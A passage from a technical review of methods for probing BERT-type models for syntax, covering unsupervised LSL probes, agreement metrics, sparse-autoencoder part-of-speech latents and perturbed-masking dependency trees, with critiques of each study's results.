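where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any score into a probability between 0 and 1. LSL replaces the single score with N scores, one for each class:

P(yes) = σ(log(e^s₁ + e^s₂ + … + e^s_N)), with sᵢ = *w*ᵢ·*x*

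If S is the sum inside the logarithm, this simplifies to S/(1 + S). This is equivalent to a softmax over N + 1 options, where the extra option means "not linked" and always has a score of 0. The probability of "linked" is the total probability of the other N options.

Suppose there are three classes and a pair of words gets the scores 2, 0 and −1:

| Class | Score | e^score | Share of the total |
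|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| 3 | −1 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| Total | | 8.76 | |

The probability that the words are linked is 8.76/9.76, or about 0.90. The probe assigns the pair to class 1, which has the largest share.

If the words are linked in the treebank, the loss is −log 0.90, or about 0.11. Swapping the scores of classes 1 and 2 wouldn't change the probability or the loss, so the treebank label doesn't indicate which class the pair belongs in. If the classes end up matching subjects and determiners, that division didn't come from the labels.

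### Two entropy terms

This loss allows the probe to put every link in the same class. It also makes that outcome more likely, because each training step raises the class scores in proportion to their shares, so a class with an early lead tends to keep it. In the example, class 1's score rises more than seven times as much as class 2's.

Michael and colleagues therefore added two terms to the loss, both based on entropy, which measures how evenly a set of shares is spread. The batch-level term is

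log N − H(average shares over a batch of examples)

It is zero when the probe uses all the classes equally and largest when it uses only one. The instance-level term is the average of H(shares) over the examples. It is zero when the probe assigns each example to a single class with full confidence.

If two pairs of words both have the shares in the table, the average shares are the same as the individual ones, with an entropy of 0.76 bits. The maximum for three classes is 1.58 bits, so the batch-level term is 0.83. If the second pair had its shares in the reverse order, the averages would be 0.44, 0.11 and 0.44, and the batch-level term would fall to 0.19. The instance-level term is 0.76 in both cases, and it would fall if the shares for each pair were more concentrated on one class.

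Neither term works well alone. In a trial on named entities (phrases such as people's names and dates), using only the batch-level term led the probe to spread its probability for a typical phrase across about 31 of its 32 classes, which is an easy way to use all the classes equally. With only the instance-level term, the probe put every entity in the same class.

Michael and colleagues gave both terms a weight of 1.5 in the main experiments. With equal weights, the two terms together favor probes whose classes carry as much information as possible about the input.

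Michael et al. chose the weights after trials on BERT-large, looking for the best agreement with the treebank's categories. The labels therefore had some influence on the method, although the probe never trained on them. If this had any effect on the agreement, it should have raised it, so it can't explain why the agreement was so low.

Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2020) developed the same kind of classifier at about the same time in *Subclass Distillation*, but they wanted a large network to divide its classes into subclasses so that a smaller network could learn more from it. They also needed an extra term to keep the classes in use, though theirs pushed the scores of different examples apart.

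### What comes before the classifier

Michael and colleagues took the rest of their probe's design from Tenney and colleagues. The probe computes a learned weighted average of the model's layers and joins the vectors of the two words end to end. A trained hidden layer then transforms the result before it reaches the LSL classifier, so the probe as a whole is nonlinear even though its final step is linear.

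For dependencies, the positive examples were linked word pairs from the English Web Treebank, and the negative examples were random unlinked pairs. Michael and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of each. The probe had 32 classes available, and preliminary trials with more classes gave similar results.

Michael et al. kept the hidden layer small to limit what the probe could learn by itself, as recommended in the work on selectivity. For each task, they trained ordinary yes-or-no probes with hidden layers of different sizes, then used the smallest size that reached at least 97% of the best accuracy. This rule needs no relation names, but it can choose a layer too small to separate the relations well. In some cases, a fully supervised probe of the chosen size was much less accurate than one with a larger hidden layer.

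An LSL probe can learn different classes depending on its random starting weights. Michael and colleagues trained five probes for each experiment, compared the classes of every pair, and kept the probe that agreed best with the other four. They report that the main patterns were consistent across runs. The patterns are therefore unlikely to be accidents of training, but all five probes could still have relied on the same superficial cue.

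### Measuring agreement

Comparing the probe's classes with UD relations is not straightforward, because the classes have no names and there may be more or fewer classes than relations. Michael and colleagues used several measures.

**B-cubed** scores each link separately. A link's precision is the share of links in its class that have the same UD label, and its recall is the share of links with that label that are in its class. The measure averages each over all links and combines the two averages into F1.

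For example, suppose there are four determiner links and two subject links. The probe puts three determiners in class A and the fourth in class B with both subjects. Precision is 0.78, recall is 0.75 and F1 is 0.76. If the probe had put all six links in one class, precision would be 0.56, recall would be 1 and F1 would be 0.71. A probe that does no sorting can therefore score almost as well as one that sorts fairly well.

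**Diversity** is the effective number of classes. It is *e* raised to the entropy of the class sizes, so 32 equal classes give 32, two equal classes give 2, and a split of 92% to 8% gives about 1.3.

**Normalised PMI** (pointwise mutual information) shows which UD labels the probe tends to group together. For two labels *a* and *b*,

nPMI = log[P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*)P(*b*))] / −log P(*a*, *b*)

where P(*a*, *b*) is the probability of finding the two labels together in a class. If each label covers 20% of the links, they should occur together with a probability of 0.04 by chance. A probability of 0.08 gives an nPMI of 0.27, and a probability of 0.01 gives −0.30. The scale runs from −1 for labels that never share a class to 1 for labels that only occur together. A probe that puts everything in one class gets 0 for every pair of labels, however high its B-cubed score.

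### Results for dependencies

The table shows the main LSL results for UD relations. The last column is the probe's accuracy on the yes-or-no question it trained on.

| Vectors | B-cubed F1 | Precision | Recall | Diversity | Accuracy, linked or not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, context-free | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.86 | 1.3 | 50% |
| BERT-large | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 11.2 | 77% |
| ELMo | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.42 | 11.1 | 67% |
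| ALBERT-large | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.41 | 9.8 | 72% |
| Multilingual BERT | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.51 | 9.4 | 73% |

ALBERT is a later variant of BERT. The UD labels have a diversity of 22.9, so the probes used about half as many effective classes as the annotators. Putting every link in one class would give an F1 of 0.11, the same score as the context-free vectors.

The supervised probe's 0.84 comes from the trials on BERT-large, where LSL reached 0.22. Either way, most of the agreement disappears when the probe is trained without the relation names.

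The scores don't reliably show which model encodes more syntax. ELMo scores higher than BERT-large here, but Tenney and colleagues found the opposite order with a supervised probe, where ELMo scored 93.9 and BERT-large 95.4. The LSL ranking also depends on details of the task. When Michael and colleagues ignored the direction of the links, multilingual BERT fell from 0.35 to 0.21 and ELMo from 0.29 to 0.21, while BERT-large rose from 0.19 to 0.23.

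### Categories that the probes did find

The probe's categories matched existing ones most clearly for named entities. Its training labels only distinguished entities from other noun phrases, not people from companies or dates. The table shows the B-cubed F1 for individual types.

| Entity type | BERT-large | ELMo |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Percentage | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| Organisation | 0.54 | 0.35 |
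| Person | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| Event | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Law | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Language | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The probe on ELMo produced a clear class of people, while the probe on BERT tended to group people with countries and nationalities. Michael and colleagues suggest that splitting rare words into pieces, as BERT does, makes names harder to recognise. They attribute the failures at the bottom of the table to a lack of specialised world knowledge. Another possible reason is the batch-level term, which rewards classes of equal size and so discourages a separate class for any rare type.

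The probes also separated small cardinal numbers from large ones, a distinction absent from the annotation. The annotation separates cardinals such as "three" from ordinals such as "third", but probes on both models grouped cardinals up to about seven with the ordinals and put larger numbers elsewhere. A supervised probe trained on the annotation could not have shown this grouping.

None of these categories is syntactic, but they show that LSL can recover a familiar category when it is prominent enough in the vectors.

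For dependencies, the probe on BERT-large did not recover individual relations nearly as well. Its nPMI scores showed broader groups:

| Group | UD relations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verb arguments | subjects, objects, oblique phrases, clauses that complete a verb | "dog" in "the dog slept" |
| "Left-heads" | determiners, possessives, compounds, adjectives, prepositions | "the" in "the dog" |
| "Right-heads" | relative clauses, other clauses that modify a noun, nouns that modify a noun | "house" in "the roof of the house" |
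| Punctuation | punctuation | the full stop |

The dependent comes before its head in the "left-heads" group and after it in the "right-heads" group. A linguist would recognise these groups as sensible, although UD makes finer distinctions within each. They are also the best evidence in the study that BERT's vectors have some grammatical organisation of their own.

### When context-free vectors score just as well

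B-cubed gives a very different picture on some of the other tasks. The table shows F1, with diversity in brackets.

| Task | Context-free BERT-large | ELMo | BERT-large | Diversity of the annotators' labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named entities | 0.26 (4.3) | 0.50 (5.1) | 0.50 (7.5) | 9.7 |
| Types of phrase | 0.34 (1.5) | 0.30 (10.2) | 0.35 (7.8) | 7.2 |
| Semantic roles | 0.26 (2.8) | 0.24 (22.4) | 0.24 (18.7) | 8.7 |
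| Coreference | 0.87 (1.6) | 0.16 (14.2) | 0.17 (15.6) | 1.0 |

The context-free vectors score 0.34 on types of phrase, such as noun phrase and verb phrase, and BERT-large scores 0.35. The context-free vectors score slightly higher than BERT-large on semantic roles, which describe who did what to whom.

The diversity scores show why. The context-free probe put most phrases into a single class, which gave it a recall of 0.80 but a precision of only 0.22. The probe on BERT-large spread them over about eight effective classes, with a precision of 0.35 and a recall of 0.34. The two F1 scores are almost equal, but only the BERT-large probe separated the phrases to any great extent. The nPMI scores for the context-free vectors were very close to zero on most tasks, which confirms this.

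In the extreme case, coreference, the probe had to decide whether two phrases refer to the same thing. Every positive example has the same label, so the perfect answer puts them all in one class. The context-free probe scored 0.87 because it hardly divided the examples.

High diversity doesn't show that the classes are meaningful either. Michael and colleagues take the 15.6 effective classes for coreference as a sign that LSL can find fine structure even where the annotation has none. But the batch-level term rewards the probe for using more classes, and there are no known categories here to check them against.

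The same doubt applies to their most interesting claim about semantic roles, that both models divide roles more finely than the annotators did. The annotation gives most verbs one numbered role for the doer and another for the thing affected, and what each number means varies by verb. For the doer role, the probe on BERT-large had a precision of 0.52 and a recall of 0.17, so it spread the role over many classes. These classes may well correspond to more specific roles, such as the eater or the breaker, but the probe may also have split the role because it had 32 classes available.

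### How much the probe can miss

Michael and colleagues describe LSL as having high specificity and low power. This means a match with a known category is strong evidence that the category is prominent in the vectors, but the method can easily miss structure that is there. The gap between 0.84 and 0.19 therefore doesn't measure how much of the syntax was produced by fitting the supervised probe.

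One reason to expect misses is that the probe can do its task without the relation names. To decide whether "dog" and "slept" are linked, it has to detect some sign of a link, but separating subjects from objects doesn't help unless their signs differ. The entropy terms push the probe to divide links into groups, but they don't favour the groups that linguists chose.

The image experiment by Müller and colleagues suggests how much a classifier of this kind can miss. They combined ten image types, such as horses and trucks, into two groups of five, then trained a network on only the two group labels while requiring it to split each group into five subclasses. When they matched the subclasses to the original types as favourably as possible, the network put 64.6% of images in the right one, compared with 39.3% without the extra term in the loss. Picking a type at random within the correct group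 would give 20%. The same type of network reached 93.5% when trained on all ten labels.

So even with ten clearly distinct categories, the classifier missed many distinctions that the network could have learned. LSL would probably do worse in a probing experiment, because the vectors there stay fixed, whereas Müller and colleagues trained the whole network.

The context-free vectors are a second example. Tenney and colleagues' supervised probe scored 80.2 with them, so they clearly contain a good deal of information about relation names, yet LSL did no better with them than a single class would. The two scores use different measures, but the gap is too large to be explained by that difference.

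The context-free probe was 50% accurate on the yes-or-no question, which is no better than guessing if the examples are balanced. It should have been able to do better by memorising. In a similar yes-or-no dataset from the same treebank, Ray Choudhury and Kalra classed 42% of the test pairs as solvable by exact memorisation from the training data. The context-free probe may have trained badly, which would make it a weak baseline for judging what BERT's context adds.

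The contextual probes did not always learn their tasks well either. The entropy terms lowered accuracy on links from 94% to 86% in the trials, and accuracy in the main experiment was 77%. In the phrase-type task, the probe on BERT-large correctly distinguished real phrases from other stretches of text only 61% of the time, so it is hard to conclude much about phrase structure from its classes.

### What the treebank and the probe still contribute

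The method is stronger on specificity, but it has limits there too. The probe is trained without relation names, but the treebank still determines which pairs of words count as linked. In "The dog slept on a mat", for example, UD links "slept" directly to "mat", so a class for such links could emerge from the UD annotation. Under the older Stanford scheme, the probe would be trained to reject the same pairs. Michael and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with another scheme.

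The trained hidden layer is a further complication, because the LSL classifier sorts that layer's output rather than the model's own vectors, and the layer learns whatever helps with the task and the entropy terms. Its limited size makes it less likely to create elaborate categories, but even a restricted probe may learn the task itself. Kunz and Kuhlmann describe a continuum from vectors that would require a probe to learn the task from scratch to vectors that contain directly readable linguistic structure. LSL makes the first extreme less plausible for the categories it finds, but it doesn't establish the second.

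Word order is probably the most serious rival explanation for the dependency groups. Two of the groups differ in whether the dependent comes before or after its head, so a probe could separate them from word order. Order alone can't explain the third group, verb arguments, because English subjects usually come before the verb and objects after it. But the heads in that group are mostly verbs, while those in the other two are mostly nouns. A probe using only the head's word class and the order of the two words could produce something close to all three groups.

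BERT's vectors contain enough information for this, since probes can read both word classes and neighbouring words from them.

Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their groups of semantic roles partly reflect surface patterns. The doer usually comes just before the verb and the thing affected just after it. Words such as "not" and "might" are recognisable from their form and position.

Results from Tenney and colleagues suggest that nearby words also account for much of what supervised probes find. They replaced ELMo's context layers with a small trained network whose input was limited to two words on either side, and it achieved 80–90% of ELMo's performance on relation names. But the network did much worse than ELMo when a word was far from its head. ELMo scored only seven points lower when eight words separated a word from its head than when the two were adjacent, so it must supply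 some information about distant words.

Michael and colleagues ran neither this comparison nor one with an untrained network, so it is unclear whether the dependency groups come from something BERT learned about syntax or would appear in any vectors that mix a word with its neighbours.

### Later attempts with fewer labels

Probing became less common in the years after this study. Graichen and colleagues found 27 probing studies of BERT-type models from 2022 and only 11 from 2023, after an influential critique of the method. Researchers have continued to ask, in other forms, whether models have grammatical categories of their own.

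Gupta, Shi and colleagues (2020) dropped even the yes-or-no question in *Deep Clustering of Text Representations for Supervision-free Probing of Syntax*. They trained a network to compress the vectors of multilingual BERT and sort them into 45 clusters, the number of tags in the Penn Treebank. They named each cluster after the most common tag among its words. The cluster's name matched the word's own tag for 77.6% of words, compared with 72.4% for k-means, a standard clustering method, on the uncompressed vectors.

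These figures are far higher than any LSL achieved for dependencies, but word classes are easier to recover, and the measure is more lenient. The experiments also still relied on the labels in small ways. The treebank supplied the number of clusters and their names and, in a second experiment on phrase types, the boundaries of each phrase.

The compression step may also add structure of its own, because it was trained partly to predict a word from the words around it. Words of the same class tend to occur in similar surroundings, so this training favours clusters that look like parts of speech. Methods that extract trees without a trained probe avoid this problem.

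Gupta and colleagues found that multilingual BERT gave better results than English BERT, even on English. This fits multilingual BERT's high LSL score for dependencies, but is a little surprising because its training was split among many languages.

A more recent approach uses sparse autoencoders, a common tool for interpreting current models. A sparse autoencoder learns, without grammatical labels, to rewrite a model's vector as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Each position in the list is called a latent. If a model divided words as linguists do, one latent might be active for nouns and another for verbs.

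Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, looked for such latents in Llama-3-8B, using an autoencoder with 131,072 latents. For each of the 17 UD tags, they used a supervised linear probe to rank the latents by how strongly each indicated the tag. They then kept the fewest top-ranked latents such that at least one was active on 95% of the words with that tag.

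They found groups of latents for the parts of speech, not a single latent for each. The groups contained 498 latents in total, of which 12% belonged to more than one group. A classifier that used only these latents was 87% accurate in cross-validation, almost as good as one that used every latent. On new text, the groups were still active on most words with the right tag, but often on other words too. They averaged 0.27 on a scale where 1 means a group responds only to its own tag and 0.06 is chance.

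Some of the overlap followed grammar, as when adjective latents were also active on nouns. The rest followed spelling or position, and one set of latents responded to the first word of a sentence whatever its class.

Bondielli and colleagues conclude that word identity plays only a minor role, because the probe scored 88% on real tags and 54% on random tags assigned to each word type. But a probe on Llama's context-free starting vectors also scored 88%. Word identity is therefore enough to reach that accuracy, which makes their conclusion doubtful. They acknowledge that a small group of latents for determiners may just reflect how few determiners there are. Since they didn't change any latents while the model was running, their experiment doesn't show whether Llama uses any of these groups to predict words.

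## Buder-Gröndahl (2024): extracting trees from BERT without a probe

The LSL probe was trained without the names of grammatical relations, but it still learned from the treebank which words are linked. *What does Parameter-free Probing Really Uncover?* (Buder-Gröndahl, 2024) studies trees extracted from BERT without any training on a treebank. The method hides words in a sentence and measures how much BERT's vectors change. In the resulting trees, 58% of words have a different head from the one in UD. Buder-Gröndahl takes this as a reason to doubt that human grammar is the right analogy for BERT, but some of the mismatch probably comes from how the method turns influence between words into a tree.

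### More than predictable labels

Buder-Gröndahl's objection to ordinary probes applies even if they are accurate. Predicting labels from a model's vectors is not enough to show that the model represents a grammatical structure. The labels must also capture how the model is organised internally, at some level of abstraction.

For example, a probe could probably learn to label English nouns with the Latin cases nominative and accusative, since BERT's vectors contain a good deal of information about subjects and objects. Its success wouldn't show that BERT itself sorts English nouns into those cases.

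The extra requirement is hard to define exactly. In the abstract of a talk, *Linguistic representations in large language models*, Buder-Gröndahl argues that some readings of "linguistic representation" make the claim about language models trivially true and others make it trivially false. If representing syntax means carrying information about it, then plain text represents it too, as Pimentel and colleagues proved. If it means storing a tree with labelled links, like a parser's output, then BERT does not represent syntax, because it contains only lists of numbers.

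Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, defends a possible middle ground, arguing that language models can acquire tacit knowledge in the philosopher Martin Davies's sense. Roughly, a system tacitly knows a rule if one internal state is the common cause of all the behaviour the rule covers. By this standard, BERT would tacitly know that determiners belong with nouns if the same state shaped its processing of every determiner. A tree alone can't establish that, however the researcher obtained it.

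### From hidden words to a tree

The method that Buder-Gröndahl tested is perturbed masking, which Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbed Masking*, designed to avoid training a probe. It relies on BERT's original task of guessing hidden words:

1. Hide word *i*, run BERT on the sentence, and save the vector at *i*'s position. BERT would use this vector to guess the hidden word.
2. Hide word *j* as well, run BERT again, and save the new vector at *i*'s position.
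3. Measure the distance between the two vectors. This is the impact of *j* on *i*.
4. Repeat this for every pair of words, in both orders, to fill a matrix.
5. Treat the impact of *j* on *i* as the score for making *j* the head of *i*, and find the tree with the highest total score.

In symbols, the impact is

f(i, j) = d(H(x without i)ᵢ, H(x without i and j)ᵢ)

where H(…)ᵢ is BERT's vector at position *i* and d is the ordinary straight-line distance. If BERT splits a word into pieces, the method hides all of them together. A 21-word sentence, which is about the average length in Buder-Gröndahl's data, has 420 impacts. Computing them takes 21 versions of the sentence with one hidden word and 210 with two.

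Here is an invented example for "The dog slept", with vectors of only two numbers. Suppose the vector at the position of "The" is (1, 2) when only "The" is hidden, and (4, 6) when "dog" is hidden too. The distance is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so "dog" has an impact of 5 on "The". The other pairs might give this matrix:

| Impact on | of "The" | of "dog" | of "slept" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | – | 5 | 3 |
| dog | 2 | – | 4 |
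| slept | 1 | 3 | – |

The matrix doesn't identify the root, so Wu and colleagues took it from the treebank. With "slept" as the root, there are three possible trees:

| Head of "The" | Head of "dog" | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| dog | slept | 5 + 4 = 9 |
| slept | slept | 3 + 4 = 7 |
| slept | The | 3 + 2 = 5 |

The first tree scores higher, and it is the correct one in UD. If the impact of "slept" on "The" were 6 instead of 3, the second tree would score higher, 10 to 9, and both other words would depend on the verb.

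Longer sentences have too many possible trees to list. The Eisner algorithm, a parsing method from 1996, finds the best one efficiently by working out the best trees for short stretches of the sentence and combining them into larger trees. It considers only trees whose links don't cross when drawn above the sentence.

Perturbed masking has no trained parameters, but it assumes that the word with the most influence on another word tends to be its head. Its algorithm also returns a tree for any matrix, even one filled with random numbers, so the trees are evidence about BERT only if they match something that the researcher did not build into the method.

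### How well the trees match UD

Wu and colleagues tested the trees on the 1,000 English sentences of the Parallel Universal Dependencies treebank (PUD) and on WSJ10, a set of 7,422 short English sentences from the Penn Treebank, converted to UD. The table gives UAS, and every method received the correct root.

| Source of the tree | WSJ10 | PUD |
|---|---|---|
| Each word's head is the next word (right-chain) | 49.5 | 35.0 |
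| Each word's head is the previous word (left-chain) | 20.6 | 10.7 |
| Untrained BERT | 16.9 | 10.2 |
| BERT, vector distance, no crossing links | 58.6 | 41.7 |
| BERT, vector distance, crossing links allowed | 51.5 | 33.2 |
| BERT, change in probability, no crossing links | 52.7 | 34.1 |

The untrained network scores 10.2, so the algorithm can't produce good dependency trees by itself. BERT's training must have put something useful into the matrix. But on PUD, the best version is only 6.7 points ahead of a rule that ignores the words, and Wu and colleagues infer that BERT mostly learned simple, local dependencies.

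Even that lead depends on the ban on crossing links. With crossing links allowed, the score on PUD fell to 33.2, below the right-chain. The ban is a sensible assumption because English trees rarely contain crossing links, but the researchers supplied that knowledge of English syntax.

The last row replaces the distance between vectors with the drop in the probability BERT assigns to the hidden word. This measure is closer to BERT's actual output, but it also does not beat the right-chain on PUD, possibly because many words are hard to guess in any case. Their probability is close to zero with or without the second word, so the drops differ too little to rank well.

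BERT's lead over the right-chain is wider when the direction of links is ignored. On PUD, BERT has a UUAS of 52.1 and the right-chain 39.9. The structural probe reached 79.8 with BERT-base, but on different text and with a different annotation scheme. Wu and colleagues also report neutral edge direction (NED), a more lenient measure on which BERT scores 69.6 and the right-chain 41.2. They infer that BERT captures relations between words without following UD's choice of heads.

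NED is a poor basis for that inference. It accepts a word's predicted head if UD has that word as its head, its dependent or its grandparent (the head of its head). The grandparent rule is meant to allow reversals such as "slept – on – mat" for UD's "slept – mat – on". But it also accepts attaching "The" to "slept" in "The dog slept", which is wrong under every mainstream theory of grammar. NED is 17.5 points higher than UUAS, so about 17.5% of words must be attached to their grandparents. By Buder-Gröndahl's counts, prepositions and similar markers with a changed head are only 8.5% of all tokens, so reversed prepositions can explain at most half of those attachments.

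Wu and colleagues also tested whether the trees were useful in practice by using them in a classifier that identifies the sentiment toward one item in a review, such as the fajitas in "I hated their fajitas, but their salads were great". The classifier gives more weight to words that are close to the item in the tree. This time they also used the matrix to choose the root.

| Source of distances | Accuracy, laptop reviews | Accuracy, restaurant reviews |
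|---|---|---|
| Position in the sentence | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Right- or left-chain | 74.4% | 80.8% |
| A standard parser | 76.1% | 81.0% |
| BERT's trees | 76.0% | 81.2% |

BERT's trees did about as well as the parser's, which Wu and colleagues present as a sign that BERT's "natural" syntax is useful even where it differs from the linguists' version. However, the parser's trees were hardly better than plain word position, and slightly worse on restaurant reviews. Because good trees help so little on this task, the result can't show much about the quality of BERT's trees.

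When reviewers complained that the trees were barely better than simple baselines, Wu and colleagues replied that the results are a lower bound on how well BERT can parse without supervision, and that nothing guarantees a match with human-designed syntax. Both points are fair, but they are hard to reconcile with the paper's claim to "prove that BERT has learned its own syntax", because a poor match with UD could mean either that BERT has a different syntax or that the method recovers its syntax badly.

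### Attraction to the root

Buder-Gröndahl repeated the experiment on PUD, got the same scores, and then examined where the trees and UD disagree. The analysis covers 21,047 tokens, including punctuation, from 993 sentences. It excludes seven other sentences because of a problem with word numbering.

The root, usually the main verb of the sentence, was the new head in 35% of the changes. Words that belong to other verbs were often attached to the root instead. The table shows how often subjects and objects received a different head, depending on the verb (or other predicate) they belong to in UD.

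| Subject or object of | Subjects changed | Objects changed |
|---|---|---|
| The root | 24% | 15% |
| An adverbial clause ("when she left") | 79% | 66% |
| A relative clause ("the book she wrote") | 81% | 78% |
| A coordinated clause ("and she left") | 83% | 66% |
| A complement clause ("I think she left") | 92% | 73% |

The complement clauses contain roughly 110 subjects, of which 101 changed heads. In 66 of those cases, the new head was the root.

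The paper's full counts show that the pattern extends well beyond subjects and objects. Excluding the roots themselves, about 27% of tokens attach to the root in UD, compared with about 40% in the BERT trees. The BERT trees assign a different head to 31% of the tokens that UD attaches to the root and to 72% of all other tokens.

A simple case is "then the commercial ends":

| Word | Head in UD | Head in the BERT tree |
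|---|---|---|
| then | ends | ends |
| the | commercial | ends |
| commercial | ends | ends |
| ends | none (root) | none (root) |

This is the same outcome as in the invented matrix after "slept" gained influence over "The". Buder-Gröndahl considers whether such trees fit the view, held by some linguists, that the determiner is the head of its phrase. They would fit if "commercial" depended on "the", but both words depend directly on the verb.

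In "I don't know why I chose her", UD attaches "why" to "chose", because it refers to the reason for choosing, but the BERT tree attaches it to "know". Buder-Gröndahl counts this as a failure to treat the embedded clause as a unit with its own structure, and more generally as a lack of recursion, the ability to put one clause or phrase inside another.

However, the influence of "know" on "why" has a grammatical basis. "Know" can introduce an embedded question, whereas a verb such as "believe" normally can't, so "know" is a useful clue when BERT has to guess the hidden word. "Chose" is useful too, but its form is also compatible with "that", "who" or no introductory word. BERT could therefore distinguish the two clauses and still produce a larger number for "know" than for "chose".

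Buder-Gröndahl suggests a similar explanation for the root's influence in general. The main verb affects both the grammar of the sentence and what it can be about, so it helps BERT guess many hidden words. If that is right, the matrix measures how informative each word is, and an informative word need not be a head. In "there was a time", the BERT tree attaches "a" to "was". Something singular is likely to follow "was", so "a" is more likely than "many", but that doesn't make "a" a syntactic dependent of "was".

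Subtracting each word's average impact before building the tree could test this. If the attraction to the root comes from the main verb's general importance, the subtraction should weaken it and make any more specific relations easier to see. Neither paper reports such a test.

The trees are not built entirely from BERT, because the treebank supplies their roots. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this may raise their scores slightly. In Buder-Gröndahl's analysis, it guarantees that UD's root is at the top of every tree, so at least one other word has to depend on it. This can't explain why so many words do. Repeating the analysis with a root chosen from the matrix would show how much difference the treebank's root makes.

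Perturbed masking has difficulty with embedded clauses, and Diego-Simón and colleagues found that trained probes also get worse at links deep in the tree. But trained probes tend to mistakenly favour nearby words, while perturbed masking often mistakenly favours a distant verb.

### Does locality explain the changes?

Buder-Gröndahl rejects the idea that BERT's trees simply prefer short links. Heads and dependents are slightly farther apart in the BERT trees than in UD, averaging 3.66 words against 3.52. The trees also don't just copy the right-chain. In "this will put new limits on …", for example, UD attaches "new" to the next word, "limits", but the BERT tree attaches it to "put", on its left.

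The average is weak evidence against locality, because the increase from links to a distant root could cancel out the decrease from links to a neighbour. Both kinds of change seem to be common among determiners. Of the 1,105 determiners that changed heads, at least 387 moved to the root. At least 348 others moved to a preposition or an adjective, which is usually right beside the determiner, as in "on the old mat".

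Locality may therefore explain many of the changes that don't involve the root. Counting how many of the new heads are adjacent words would test this better than comparing averages.

Some of the new heads are also hard to defend in any theory of grammar. In the BERT trees, 404 tokens have a punctuation mark as their new head. UD's own rules for punctuation are conventions, but leaving out punctuation tokens barely affects the share of changed heads, which rises from 58% to 59%.

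### Reversed prepositions

Prepositions are the best candidate for a real difference in grammar. In "browse at the morning market", UD attaches "market" to "browse" and "at" to "market", while the BERT tree makes "market" depend on "at". In "plenty of other military hardware", the BERT tree attaches "of" to "plenty", whereas UD attaches it to "hardware". The older Stanford scheme handles prepositions the same way as the BERT trees, and Wu and colleagues had noticed the same reversal in "It closed on Sunday".

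Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD), a more recent alternative to UD, makes the preposition the head. Buder-Gröndahl notes that BERT's trees might agree better with SUD but does not test this. Most of the trees would still disagree with SUD because, like UD, it keeps the arguments of different clauses apart and attaches adjectives to nouns.

The paper describes headedness in prepositional phrases as systematically flipped, but the pattern seems weaker in its counts. UD attaches about 600 nouns to the root as obliques, the relation that "market" has to "browse". In the BERT trees, about 53% of these nouns keep the root as their head, and only 97, or 16%, have a preposition as their head instead.

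Prepositions themselves change heads more often, about 72% of the time when they introduce an oblique. But in 521 of those 877 changes, the new head is the root. If the phrase modifies the main verb, attaching its preposition to that verb could be a reversal or another case of attraction to the root. Attaching the noun to the preposition is a clearer sign of a reversal, and it is much less common.

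Results from trained probes suggest the opposite. In *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* (2020), Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues trained structural probes on UD and SUD versions of the same treebanks in 13 languages. They probed multilingual BERT and a separate ELMo model for each language, and combined the distance and depth probes to obtain directed trees.

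On average, the probes recovered UD trees more accurately. UD led by 3 UAS points in layer 7 of multilingual BERT and by 4 with a weighted average of all layers. The lead exceeded 10 points in Italian and Japanese. Basque, Turkish and, to a lesser extent, Finnish went against the trend, mainly in BERT's first four and last two layers. Accuracy differed most on function words such as prepositions and auxiliaries.

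UD's lead may be due more to the shape of the trees than to the models. SUD places function words between content words, which makes its trees taller. In English, the longest path from the root down to a word averages 3.48 links in UD and 5.11 in SUD. Across the 13 languages, the increase in height correlated with UD's lead (0.82). The exceptions, Basque, Turkish and Finnish, fit this account because they express many relations through word endings and have few prepositions, so their trees have similar heights in both schemes.

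Kulmizev and colleagues trained full parsers on both schemes to check whether SUD is harder to learn. The parsers scored 89.9 on UD and 89.6 on SUD, not a significant difference. That rules out a general problem with SUD, but not a problem specific to the structural probe, whose single linear map may fit tall trees less well.

So a trained probe favours UD, while perturbed masking produces some SUD-like links. The experiments used different versions of BERT and the methods have different biases, so an apparent preference for one scheme is weak evidence of how the model itself treats prepositions.

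### Phrase trees from the same matrix

Wu and colleagues also used the matrix to build trees of nested phrases. Their algorithm splits the sentence so that words in the same part have a high impact on each other and words in different parts have a low impact. It then splits each part the same way until only single words remain.

Niu, Lu and colleagues (2022) reexamined the results in *Using Roark-Hollingshead Distance to Probe BERT's Syntactic Competence*. They mainly compared the trees extracted from BERT with right-branching trees, which split off the first word of every phrase, as in [The [dog [slept [on [a mat]]]]]. They also ran the algorithm with random vectors in place of BERT's, and with the correct phrase heights from the treebank. The table gives F1 scores.

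| Source of the tree | WSJ10 | Standard Penn Treebank test set |
|---|---|---|
| Right-branching | 56.7 | 39.8 |
| Algorithm with random vectors | 51.6 | 29.7 |
| Algorithm with BERT | 58.0 | 42.1 |
| Algorithm with correct phrase heights | 67.0 | 50.1 |

BERT's trees score only 1.3 and 2.3 points higher than right-branching trees. They also resemble right-branching trees more than they resemble the treebank's, scoring 78.6 and 56.1 when right-branching trees are the answer key.

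Much of this structure comes from the algorithm. With random vectors, it scores 51.6 on short sentences, only 6.4 points below its score with BERT. Niu and colleagues conclude that a method without trained parameters can still contain rigid assumptions about what trees look like.

Niu and colleagues also tested the idea behind the method directly. If words in the same small phrase influence each other strongly, the impact between two adjacent words should be lower when the smallest phrase containing both is higher in the tree, so impact and height should have a strong negative correlation. The correlation they found was weak and positive, between 0.15 and 0.37 depending on how they calculated it.

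The last row of the table complicates their criticism. Niu and colleagues prove that phrase heights contain enough information to rebuild a binary tree, yet the algorithm scores only 50.1 on the standard test set when given these heights. Some of the shortfall in BERT's score must therefore come from the algorithm, which would produce poor trees even from a model that encoded phrase structure perfectly.

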